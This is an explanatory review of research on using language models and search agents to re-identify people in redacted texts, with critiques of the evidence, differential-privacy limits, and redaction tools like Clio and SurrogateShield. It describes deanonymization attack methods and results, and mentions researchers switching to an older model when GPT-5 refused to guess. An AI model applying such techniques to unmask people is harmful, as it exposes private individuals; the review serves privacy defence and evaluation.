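AgentDoxx tests each of two models at different reasoning settings, which gives a cleaner comparison than testing different models against each other. Across the 822 people, more reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 24.8% to 38.7% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 38.9% to 48.1%. One reason is that more reasoning led the models to follow up on names. At its minimal setting, GPT-5 Mini sent all its searches at once and almost never searched for the right person by name. At the high setting, it searched for the right person by name in 33.8% of the interviews.

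A newer model can make up for less reasoning. Terra without reasoning did as well as GPT-5 Mini with extensive reasoning, and took 13 seconds per interview instead of 127.

*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tested how much reasoning helps an attacker, depending on what the attacker can look up. The study used 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the identifying passages for masking. To try to restore each masked passage, the attacker retrieves related documents from a collection, passes the most relevant extracts to a small Qwen model, and inserts the model's guess into the ruling before moving to the next gap.

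They compared an ordinary and a reasoning version of the same model, each with two collections of documents. One collection contained general material, such as court summaries, legal reports and AI-written articles about the cases, and the other contained the original rulings. The table shows the share of masked passages that the attacker restored word for word when it filled in the gaps in order of confidence, starting with the highest.

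| Documents available | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| General material | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| Original rulings | 42.8% | 55.0% |

Reasoning helped much more when the answer was in the documents. With only general material, the model restored direct identifiers about 6% of the time with or without reasoning. A model can't deduce a name that isn't in its sources and that it hasn't memorized. Having the original rulings helped far more than reasoning did, even though reasoning made the model take 25 times as long.

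Charpentier and Lison also improved the attack by running it several times. An early mistake can mislead the model about later gaps, so they filled in the gaps in different orders and combined the guesses, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If two runs suggest Turin with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a third suggests Milan with 0.7, Turin wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

With general material, combining the runs raised the ordinary model from 12.1% to 14.5%, the same gain that reasoning produced. With the original rulings, it raised the reasoning version from 55.0% to 57.2%. An attacker can get somewhat better results from an existing model by using more computing power. These gains come from a single model with 4 billion parameters, and Charpentier and Lison note that the gains might be smaller for larger models. Restoring a masked passage also doesn't necessarily identify the person.

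### Models released since

Wen and Li's strongest attackers are no longer the strongest models available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model newer than Terra and describes it as state-of-the-art at browsing the web, which is most of what a search agent does. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, second in mid-November, both overall and for factual knowledge. A model with more factual knowledge probably also recognizes more people from memory.

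Kimi K3 also has a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks, so it may have improved more at searching than at recalling facts about people. Anyone can now download and run it, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Wen and Li tested none of these newer models. They are keeping the interviews private to prevent misuse, but are designing a service that would let other researchers run new attackers on the same 822 people.

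## Are the attacks weaker than they look?

A successful attack on redacted text is poor evidence that the redaction failed if the attacker already knew the answer. Ochs and Habernal think this is true of the earlier attacks they reviewed, and that the reported success rates are therefore much too high.

### Attackers that already knew the answer

In one of the criticized experiments, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave language models short biographies of celebrities in which software had replaced the names, ages and places with labels. One biography described an actress famous for her part in a film franchise and for her outspoken feminism. GPT-4 filled in Emma Watson, Hermione Granger and Harry Potter. The older GPT-3 recognized 59% of the celebrities in the test.

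Ochs and Habernal got ChatGPT to solve the same puzzle from a few keywords, so it didn't need most of the biography. They also point out that Angelina Jolie and her Lara Croft films fit the masked text just as well. If the biography had been about Jolie, the guess "Emma Watson" from the same redacted text would have counted as a success for the redactor. The score therefore depends partly on how famous the subjects are.

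Lukas and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-2 models on original texts, including the Enron emails and rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They then masked the same texts with Presidio and had the models fill the gaps. The models restored up to 15% of the names in the emails and 18% of those in the rulings, while GPT-2 models trained on the masked versions restored none. The first models had memorized the names from the original texts, so the result is a good reason not to train models on private text but little evidence against Presidio.

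In a study by Morris and colleagues (2022), the attacking model identified some people from Wikipedia biographies even with 95% of the words masked. Its training data had included those biographies.

The human-rights rulings have a similar problem. Charpentier and Lison, who tested their attack on these rulings, acknowledge that most language models have probably seen the unmasked versions. One of the names they recovered belonged to a Polish government official who also appears in other rulings, so it was never private.

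The attacker's memory doesn't seem to have helped it much in that study, though. With only general material to consult, the attacker restored few direct identifiers. Its high scores came from being allowed, by design, to look up the originals.

### Two tests on unfamiliar texts

Ochs and Habernal then ran two small attacks on texts that the attacking model was unlikely to have seen. The first used 28 announcements that Czech courts had posted online in October 2018, often with people's names, birth dates and home addresses. The courts delete the links after at most 30 days, but these files had stayed on the server, probably by mistake, and the researchers found them by chance. They machine-translated the announcements into English.

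The second used transcripts of 41 YouTube travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views. All went online after OpenAI released the attacking model, gpt-oss-120B, in August 2025, so they can't have been in its training data.

Presidio masked both sets. The attacker read one document at a time, listed any clues left in it, and made three guesses for each mask. A guess counted only if it matched the original wording exactly.

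| | Czech court announcements | Travel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Masked passages | 805 | 1,120 |
| Passages restored | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Highest share in one document | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Documents with nothing restored | 11 of 28 | 10 of 41 |
| Places restored | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Personal names restored | 0.8% | 15.5% |

Hardly any of these successes exposed a private person. In the court announcements, the attacker recovered only two of the 243 masked names (0.8%). Ochs and Habernal explain that one sentence containing a name appeared three times in a document, and Presidio had missed the name once, so the attacker could copy it into the other two gaps. In the videos, most of the recovered names belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and Monty Python. The attacker never recovered the video makers' names from their introductions.

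Places were easier to guess. One family's transcript still mentioned an "I Love NY" gift shop and giant billboards, and the model used these to guess New York and Times Square. Ochs and Habernal count even this as leakage, because the model had learned about Times Square in training. That standard is too strict, because every attacker knows something about the world, and a redactor who leaves such clues in a text has made a mistake.

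The scoring can also understate or overstate the attacks' success. A guess of "New York City" counted as a failure where the original said "New York". When the model had no clues, it guessed common Czech names such as Jan Novák, so a real Jan Novák would have counted as exposed, although his name is among the hardest to trace to one person.

### The Swiss court rulings

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested far more rulings. They could check the models' answers because they worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which masks people's names before it publishes a ruling but knows who they are. Out of 7,673 rulings, the models named one person correctly.

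The researchers tested GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, on only 50 of these rulings. It kept replying that the person wasn't mentioned in the text. They suspect OpenAI trained it to protect privacy, so the test can't show whether GPT-4 could name anyone.

GPT-4 did far better on Wikipedia biographies with the name masked. For 71% of them, at least one of its five guesses contained part of the right name. This measure is generous, since "Max Orwell" would count as a match for George Orwell, but the difference supports Ochs and Habernal's point about famous people.

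For seven other rulings, the researchers had already identified the person by hand from newspaper reports. None of the models could name any of the seven from the ruling alone. But GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five cases when software searched about 1,700 articles and gave it the most relevant extracts.

Ochs and Habernal object that the newspapers had already printed these names, so masking had nothing left to protect. But a ruling can contain details that the newspapers left out, and linking the two reveals who those details are about. Sweeney's voter list was also public, and it helped expose people's diagnoses. Being linked to a case can also do lasting harm. Over about a decade, Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes after somebody had identified a convicted person.

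Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal for now, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited their result as evidence of low risk. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because their models worked from memory or from articles the researchers had collected, whereas a current search agent can search for articles itself. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with such an agent and a court to check its answers.

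### Who can check the answers?

To score an attack, researchers need to know the right answers, but those answers must not be in the attacking model's training data. Ochs and Habernal argue that no data openly available to researchers meets both conditions. Public collections of medical notes come with the names already removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a guess is right. If the originals are public too, they may be in the model's training data.

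Texts written by AI come with known answers, but they can distort the results. A model asked to invent an American may call him James Smith, and the attacking model may guess "James Smith" for the same reason, which makes the attack look too strong. Invented texts may also lack the connections between details found in real people's writing, which makes the attack look too weak.

That leaves private text. Companies and hospitals rarely let outsiders study theirs, and when they do, other researchers usually can't repeat the work. Ochs and Habernal asked their ethics board for permission to use leaked documents, and promised to publish only the method and summary statistics. The board refused for three reasons:

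- It considered research on leaked personal data without consent illegal for a public institution.
- It feared that a published attack could expose people in redacted texts that are already online.
- It thought that synthetic data might do instead.

Ochs and Habernal reply that security researchers publish attacks on encryption so that others can build better defences. They admit that nobody can protect a text that is already public, but think publishing attacks would at least stop people from releasing more texts with weak protection.

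They conclude that public researchers can't currently test redaction in a way that is transparent, repeatable and trustworthy. Such tests are probably hard to repeat, but a test can still be trustworthy if the data's owner checks the answers, as the Swiss court did.

EU law requires Google's owner, Alphabet, to give competing search engines access to anonymized search records. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people in a sample of Google searches. They chose 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences, built profiles of them from public sources, and looked for their searches in the data. Google then checked the suspected matches.

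The team re-identified 0.094% of the people, or about 93. Each verified match took an average of three hours and cost about €105, which the researchers consider too cheap to deter an attacker. The low success rate is hard to compare with the interview results, partly because many of the people may not have been in the sample. The team also tried starting from unusual searches and looking for who made them, but this rarely worked.

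D'Entremont and colleagues consider the risk of re-identification insignificant because 0.094% is below the 0.47% limit they set in advance. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a critique of the same data release, objects to a similar argument by the European Commission, which acknowledged that Alphabet's own tests re-identified some people but said this had not happened "at scale". The critique replies that anonymization is meant above all to protect the people whose records are rarest, and an average is a poor measure of the risk to them.

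### Results that don't depend on memory

Several newer attacks mostly avoid the memory problem. Ko and colleagues had models link people across invented tables, so there was nothing to remember. In January 2026, Li reported matching some of Anthropic's interviews to publications. Anthropic had released the transcripts the month before, so the models had probably not trained on them. Desai and colleagues used peer reviews that had never been public.

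Some of the identifications in AgentDoxx also depended on search, since Wen and Li found that the models could seldom repeat them from memory.

Lermen and colleagues note that their attack improved when the model reasoned for longer, and take this as evidence that memory alone can't explain its success. But reasoning may also help a model recall what it has memorized, which weakens this evidence.

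Search can also contaminate the results. When Wen and Li first attacked all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, they got a confident answer for 124. In 60 of those, the model had simply found the published dataset that the interview came from.

If an attack works because the model memorized the original text, the result is misleading about texts that have never been public. A result that relies on memorized public facts about the person does apply to other people with a similar public record, because a real attacker can use the same model. It makes no difference to Helen whether a model finds the report about the flooded clinic through a search or memorized it in training.

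Ochs and Habernal mainly ask whether the redaction software is at fault, and Presidio can't fairly be blamed for what a newspaper article reveals. But a hospital that wants to publish a patient's notes needs to know whether anybody could identify the patient, so it has to take the article into account.

Even an attack that relies on a model having memorized the original text can be realistic. If an AI company trained a model on its users' conversations and later published redacted copies of them, an attacker could use that model to fill in the missing text, much as Lukas and colleagues did.

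### Errors in both directions

Other features of these tests can also make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be in practice.

| Feature of the test | Where it occurs | How the attack probably looks |
|---|---|---|
| People had linked their accounts to their real names | Lermen and colleagues | Too strong |
| People had introduced themselves on Reddit | Wen and Li | Too strong |
| People had rare combinations of details | Krčo and colleagues | Too strong |
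| The attacking model also wrote the texts | Krčo and colleagues | Unclear |
| A newer model refused, so an older one attacked | Krčo and colleagues | Too weak |
| The attacker couldn't search the web | Ochs and Habernal; Nyffenegger and colleagues | Too weak |

Lermen and colleagues accept that their attack would identify a smaller share of people who take more care to stay anonymous. They argue that it shouldn't name the wrong person more often, since a well-calibrated attacker can decline to guess. This is plausible but untested. A careful person's vague profile may resemble those of more strangers, which could lead to more wrong matches.

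Krčo and colleagues tried newer models as the attacker in RAT-Bench, but GPT-5 often refused to guess personal details, so they used the less capable GPT-4.1. A refusal lowers the attack's score without making the text safer, because a real attacker can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the benchmark's texts. It may be unusually good at interpreting hints it wrote, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. But real people may give themselves away in ways that GPT-4.1 wouldn't include in its texts.

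The choice of score can hide a leak too. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* compares the probability that an attacker gives to the true answer before and after reading the text:

leakage = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the attacker gives the right sex a probability of 50% before reading and 90% afterwards, the leakage is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. This formula corrects for lucky guesses like Jan Novák, because it counts only what the text adds. But negative results count as zero, so a text that misleads the attacker looks perfectly private.

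To show the problem, the researchers reversed the clues to people's sex in medical case descriptions, writing "she" for "he" and "husband" for "wife". This misled the attacker in 74% of cases and got the best privacy score of all the methods compared on the same cases. But the information was still there, and when the researchers told the attacker about the swap, the average probability it gave to the right answer rose from 25% to 77%.

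### When the attacker names the wrong person

A failed attack can still harm someone by naming the wrong person. In AgentDoxx, attackers that found the right name but settled on a different answer named a specific innocent person 81.6% of the time. This happened in only about 7% of the cases where the right name turned up, but the attackers also named innocent people when their searches never found it.

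The attacking model's confidence is only a partial safeguard against wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 97% of the answers it rated as very high confidence, but on only 44% of those it rated as high. The risk also depends on the person's job. Across all the models, 90% of the confident answers about professors were right, compared with 48% of those about actors.

For the real Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li repeated the attack up to four times and accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times. Of the 72 interviews for which an earlier run had named somebody, only 42 passed this test. Many of the other 30 names probably belonged to people who had never been interviewed. Repeating the attack can't rule out a wrong person who happens to fit the transcript well. Wen and Li don't publish the names, partly because some may belong to unrelated people.

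Suppose an attacker wrongly attributes Helen's interview to a nurse in another town whose clinic also flooded. The nurse's employer might ask why she lets a chatbot draft letters to patients' families, and she couldn't easily prove that she never gave the interview. The researcher could clear her by confirming that she wasn't in the study, but that would narrow the search for anyone still looking for Helen.

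## What protects a text however strong the attacker is?

A redactor can test a text against today's best model, but next year's may still identify the person. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much the published output can depend on any one person's data, whoever reads it and whatever else they know. It works well for totals, such as how many nurses use a chatbot, but for a single interview it either makes the text useless or guarantees almost no privacy.

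### What ε limits

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, shows the idea. Suppose a researcher asks nurses whether they let a chatbot draft letters to families, and each nurse secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Nurses who use a chatbot this way then answer yes 75% of the time and the others 25%, so a yes from any one nurse is weak evidence that she uses one. But if 40% of the nurses answer yes, the researcher can estimate that about 30% use one, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

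The general definition compares two sets of data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in R]

Changing one person's record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. In the coin survey that factor is 75/25 = 3, so ε is about 1.1. ε is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

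The same factor limits how far an attacker's odds can shift. The last column shows what happens to an attacker who starts out 1% sure of something about Helen.

| ε | e^ε | The 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain. The procedure may leak much less in practice, but any protection beyond the guarantee depends on how strong the attacker is.

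Even a small ε limits only what Helen's own record adds. It can't stop an attacker from learning about her from the local newspaper.

### Why a single text is so hard to protect

The coin survey has two possible answers, but an interview could contain almost anything. To protect each text separately, a redactor has to treat any two texts as neighbours, which *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes as a much stricter requirement. With a small ε, the redactor would have to be almost as likely to produce the same published text from a plumber's complaint about invoices as from Helen's interview.

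Many methods therefore work word by word. They turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, add random noise, and replace the word with one close to the result. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, show why the advertised ε can mislead. If each word's probability can change by a factor of e^ε, the probability of a text with n words can change by e^ε multiplied by itself n times, or e^(nε). For a 100-word text:

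| ε per word | ε for the whole text | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 1 | 100 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2 × 10^434 |

A redactor can't simply choose the top row, because a language has too many words. If a method keeps the original word with probability p, every other word in the vocabulary must also turn into that word with a probability of at least p/e^ε. For a vocabulary of V equally common words, this means that on average

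p ≤ 1 / (1 + (V − 1) / e^ε)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and ε = 1, even the best possible method leaves fewer than one word in 18,000 unchanged. With ε = 10, it can leave up to 31% unchanged. Replacing words with close synonyms makes the text more readable than one would expect from these figures, but a per-word ε small enough to protect a whole text leaves little of it.

Some methods report a small ε by using a looser definition, in which the permitted factor is e^(ε × distance) and the distance measures how much two texts differ. Mattern and colleagues point out that longer texts are usually further apart because they have more words. The budget still grows with length, but the growth appears in the distance instead of in ε. Switching to this definition doesn't change what the software does to the text.

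They found other weaknesses too. The output always has as many words as the original, so the guarantee doesn't cover texts of different lengths. When they applied one such method to 1,000 words at ε = 10, 7.8% of the replacements were a different part of speech, such as an adjective for a noun, which would probably cause a grammatical error about every 13 words. The methods also keep the sentence structure, which can be enough to identify a writer. On film and business reviews, they gave little protection against modern authorship attacks.

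### Differential privacy against a search agent

Li and colleagues' test on the 53 Anthropic interviews included a word-by-word method, which *DP-MLM* (2024) describes. A masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, proposes replacements that fit the context, and the software picks one at random. The budget applies to each token, meaning a word or part of a word. The table shows how many of the 53 people each attacker identified at five of the seven settings.

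| ε per token | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

At ε = 10, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the useful content survived. At ε = 140, 59.3% of it survived and the attackers identified up to 10 people. The drop between the last two rows is probably chance, since the method is random and there are only 53 interviews. AURA, which has no formal guarantee, kept more content than this and left fewer people identifiable when it used an adaptive list.

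The guarantee means almost nothing even in the top row, where a 100-token passage has a total ε of 1,000. People were protected there because the text had become useless. Masking the identifiers first doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ochs and Habernal cite an experiment in which combining masking with differentially private rewriting made the text much less useful, even at values of ε too high to protect anyone.

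An attacker can also undo some of the replacements. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out the best strategy for an attacker who knows how the software picks words. Suppose the published text contains "doctor", and the software turns "surgeon" into "doctor" 10% of the time and "nurse" into "doctor" 5% of the time. If "nurse" is four times as common as "surgeon" in texts of this kind, it is twice as likely to be the original word (4 × 5% against 1 × 10%). The surrounding words can shift the odds further.

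In practice, the attacker estimates these frequencies from similar texts. On a collection of film reviews with ε = 4, this method recovered 46.4% more words than the best earlier attack. The result is consistent with differential privacy, since a factor of e^4, or about 55, still lets an attacker guess well.

The calculation also helps a redactor because it gives a maximum success rate for any attacker with the same information, so the redactor doesn't have to guess how good future models will be. However, the version that accounts for context is only an approximation, and an attacker who has read about the flood in Alder Falls has more information than the calculation assumes.

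### Publishing only totals

Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when the output is a count. If each person can change the count by at most one, adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 1, a count of 3,000 nurses is typically off by about one, and the result barely depends on whether Helen is included. The noise doesn't grow with the number of people, so large counts stay almost exact, but a count of one or two becomes meaningless. Each further count about the same people uses up more of the privacy budget.

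A researcher who gets only counts has to decide in advance what to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude. One model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then describes each remaining group, and an AI auditor removes any description that still contains private information. Helen's chats might end up in a group described as drafting letters to patients' families, with no mention of the river.

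Tamkin and colleagues say that such rich descriptions make formal guarantees difficult to apply, so they tested the system instead. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but most of the private examples were harmless descriptions with invented details, such as names and addresses, inserted. Such details are easier to spot than a revealing combination of ordinary facts.

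Clio can't show rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it discards small groups. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit that protect privacy in research, and authorized staff can trace results back to accounts.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and tries to learn the diagnosis from Clio's published descriptions. The attacker can also add conversations to the data before Clio analyses it. The targets were 100 synthetic medical chats, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. With Claude models running the system, the attacker answered confidently for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. With Qwen models, the attacker answered confidently for 65 and was right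 for about 98% of them.

The attack works less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the number of patients exposed fell from 26 with 1,000 other conversations to 8 with 10,000 and 2 with 100,000. Real studies use more conversations than that, so the risk to any one user is probably small. But for the two patients still exposed among 100,000 conversations, the attacker's answer was certain and correct.

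The attacks across all the models produced 163 descriptions that revealed a diagnosis, and Clio's auditor rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them its best privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common details. Sweeney had exposed the same mistake in hospital records a quarter of a century earlier.

Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, disputes that the attack is practical. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an audit by privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users from published results and identified nobody. They linked one group to a popular open-source tool, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. The company considers planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile,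 because an attacker wouldn't know the study's questions or dates in advance, and the conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design early, and that the audit didn't consider such an attacker. Each side could be right about the attacker it has in mind. Anthropic's argument is good evidence that the published results are safe for now. But it relies on secrecy and the cost of an attack, both of which can change, so it doesn't show that the results are safe from every attacker.

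Urania is a differentially private alternative to Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked it too, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right at ε = 25, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 100% at ε = 50. Both values of ε are far too high for a meaningful guarantee, so the improvement at ε = 25 is another test result, not a mathematical guarantee. Even at these settings, Urania covers fewer topics than Clio. Its guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so the total ε for someone with 20 conversations in the data can be 20 times as high.

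Exact totals can leak information even without free-text descriptions. In Anthropic's example, a group has 100 conversations, and 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The report leaves out the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one person. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organization. Adding noise to the counts would hide that person's presence.

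### Inventing new texts

For researchers who need to read whole interviews, a data owner can train a language model on the real interviews and publish synthetic ones. Ordinary training isn't safe enough, because the model may memorize and repeat names. Differentially private training limits how much each document can change the model at every step and adds noise to the changes. The privacy guarantee then covers everything the model writes, so the owner can publish as many synthetic interviews as needed without using more of the privacy budget.

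Krčo and colleagues report that this has shown promise in simple settings, but that it needs many documents and involves a difficult trade-off between privacy and utility. As with counts, the noise matters less when many people contribute, so a collection the size of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews may well be too small.

The guarantee usually protects a single document, so it assumes that each person's details appear in only one document. If thirty of Helen's colleagues also describe the night of the flood, the model can learn about that night from their accounts, and perhaps about the nurse who was on shift.

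Synthetic interviews can show what people commonly talk about, but nobody can quote them as evidence of what a real person said. They tend to leave out unusual cases, and a surprising pattern in them might come from the model rather than the interviewees. The only way to find out is to check the original interviews.

### Letting researchers in without letting the data out

A data owner can also keep the texts and let researchers send in questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic's staff read every description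 before the researchers received them, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study.

This was enough for substantial research. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

The researchers can't leak conversations they have never seen, but nothing guarantees that the results are safe. Their safety depends on Clio's protections and the staff's review. Users also have to trust Anthropic to keep the original conversations secure.

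The main drawback for research is that nobody can check Claude's answers against the conversations, so a badly worded question can lead Claude to put conversations in the wrong categories without anyone noticing. Anthropic had the groups test their questions on public chats, where they could read the originals, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected such an error. It also found the process slow and expensive, which makes it hard to offer to many researchers.

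A hospital or university could instead let approved researchers read the original texts on its own computers, and check anything they want to take out. The researchers could then study unusual cases and correct misunderstandings, while a search agent outside would have no text to search. But the protection would depend on which researchers are admitted, and one of them might be a former colleague of Helen's who could recognize her.

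## When is automated redaction good enough to rely on?

How good a redaction has to be depends on who will read the text and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Current tools are a sensible precaution for keeping patients' names out of a chatbot company's logs. They also work well enough for hospital notes that only a known group of researchers can read, provided the hospital has tested the tools on its own notes. They aren't good enough on their own for publishing a detailed interview.

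### Filtering a prompt before it leaves the computer

Suppose Helen asks a chatbot for help with a letter:

> Write to Peter Lowe about his mother Edith, who fell at our clinic in Alder Falls.

A filter on her computer could send this instead:

> Write to Martin Shaw about his mother Joan, who fell at our clinic in Fairmont.

The chatbot drafts a letter to Martin Shaw, and the filter puts the real names back before Helen sees it.

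*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a filter that works this way. The filter detects identifiers with patterns and a tagger, as Presidio does, and has a second small model check the uncertain cases. It replaces each detail with an invented one of the same type and records the swap in an encrypted table that never leaves the device. It keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the real details for the user and one with the invented details for the chatbot company. Chatbots receive the earlier conversation with each new message, so a filter that cleaned only the newest message would send the real names with every follow-up question.

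Some questions don't work with a false location. If the user wants a restaurant near a certain address, SurrogateShield keeps the street and changes the house number by two to eight. It replaces the whole address if the message mentions a sensitive subject such as abortion or domestic violence.

The filter scored 98.87% on a combined measure of precision and recall across 1,124 test prompts. Jathanna chose some of the detection thresholds using the same prompts, so the filter would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Replacing private details with invented ones preserved meaning better than using labels such as [PERSON], scoring 94.85% against 81.59% on a standard similarity measure.

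Jathanna then gave a Claude model 100 filtered prompts and told it to recover the original details. It recovered none, compared with 1.53% when the filter used labels. This is weak evidence of privacy because the software invents "Martin Shaw" without reference to Peter Lowe, so the model could recover the real name only from the rest of the message. The model was also told to restore the missing values, not to work out whom the message was about. If Helen mentions the night the river flooded the clinic, SurrogateShield would probably send that unchanged because it has no category for it.

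PAPILLON, a research system from 2024, can leave out such a story. A small model on the user's computer writes a new prompt for the stronger remote model, then uses the reply to write the final answer. OpenAI's Privacy Filter only detects personal information, and it missed at least one name in two thirds of the Californian police cases.

The attacker here is somebody with access to the chatbot company's records, such as a hacker, a dishonest employee or a government with a legal order. The company usually knows who Helen is because she has an account, so the filter protects her patients more than it protects her. A missed name reaches one company instead of the whole internet. Helen may be able to delete the conversation, but she can't check whether every copy is gone.

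A filter that catches most names is still better than no filter, as long as Helen doesn't trust it with details she would otherwise have left out. She also has to watch for errors caused by the swaps. If the filter replaces a child's date of birth with an adult's, for example, the chatbot may suggest the wrong dose.

### Sharing hospital notes with known researchers

Hospitals often want to remove identifiers from clinical notes on their own computers and then let approved researchers read the notes. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this, described in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*. They trained one small model on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital and another entirely on synthetic Dutch notes. The table shows the share of identifying characters that these models and two other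 tools found in real notes.

| Detector | Hospital notes | General practice notes |
|---|---|---|
| MedDeID, trained on hospital notes | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| MedDeID, trained on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model | 84.2% | 60.8% |
| DEDUCE, an older Dutch tool that uses rules | 75.9% | 57.2% |

On the hospital notes, the hospital-trained model did about as well as the two people who had marked the identifiers (98.8% and 98.5%), and it removed only 0.24% of the other text. It took 18 seconds to process 300 notes, while the general language model took more than three hours.

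The second column is more useful to a hospital that wants to adopt somebody else's tool. Every detector did worse on the general practice notes, and the hospital-trained model lost its lead over the one trained on synthetic text. The practice notes also contained more identifiers, with about 40 marked per note compared with 14 in the hospital notes. If the better model in each setting missed whole identifiers at random at these rates, about one hospital note in seven would still contain an identifier, and so would nearly every practice note. This estimate is rough because the rates were measured in characters, not whole identifiers, and a tool's misses tend to cluster.

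Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, report lower figures for a system built at Stanford, which found 88% of the identifiers in Stanford notes and 77% in notes from another institution. But they counted a detection only if it had the right category and nearly the right boundaries. The system covered 99% and 95% of the identifying text when measured by characters, regardless of category, as in the table above. The drop between institutions is still a concern. By the stricter measure, recall fell from 79% to 39% for hospital names and from 85% to 56% for phone numbers. Posada and colleagues suspect that local abbreviations and number formats caused the drop.

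Both systems replace identifiers in ways that keep the notes useful. They shift all of a patient's exact dates by the same number of days, so a follow-up call two weeks after an appointment stays two weeks after it. TIDE 2.0 also uses a secret key to choose false names. The same name always gets the same false name under that key, so researchers can follow one patient through many notes, and the hospital doesn't need a list linking real names to false ones. If the hospital changes the key for its next release, nobody can use the false names to link the two releases.

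False names also help hide any real name the software misses. Readers can't easily tell it from the invented names around it, whereas it would be obvious among [NAME] labels.

Replacement can fail too. MedDeID handled 3.4% of the dates and ages in the hospital notes incorrectly, and 6.0% in the practice notes, including detection errors. Posada and colleagues checked that TIDE 2.0 preserves the intervals between dates and makes replacements consistently, but they point out that this check wasn't a re-identification attack. Neither system is designed to remove a distinctive event from a patient's history.

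Relying on automated redaction can be acceptable when the readers are few and known, as when a hospital shares patient notes with researchers. The likely risks are a curious researcher, someone who recognizes a patient by accident, and a thief who copies the files. The hospital can require researchers to sign an agreement, and it can log what they open and withdraw their access. It can also correct the tool and process the stored notes again. It can't make a researcher forget a name the tool missed, but a miss probably exposes one patient to a few people who could lose their careers for misusing the information.

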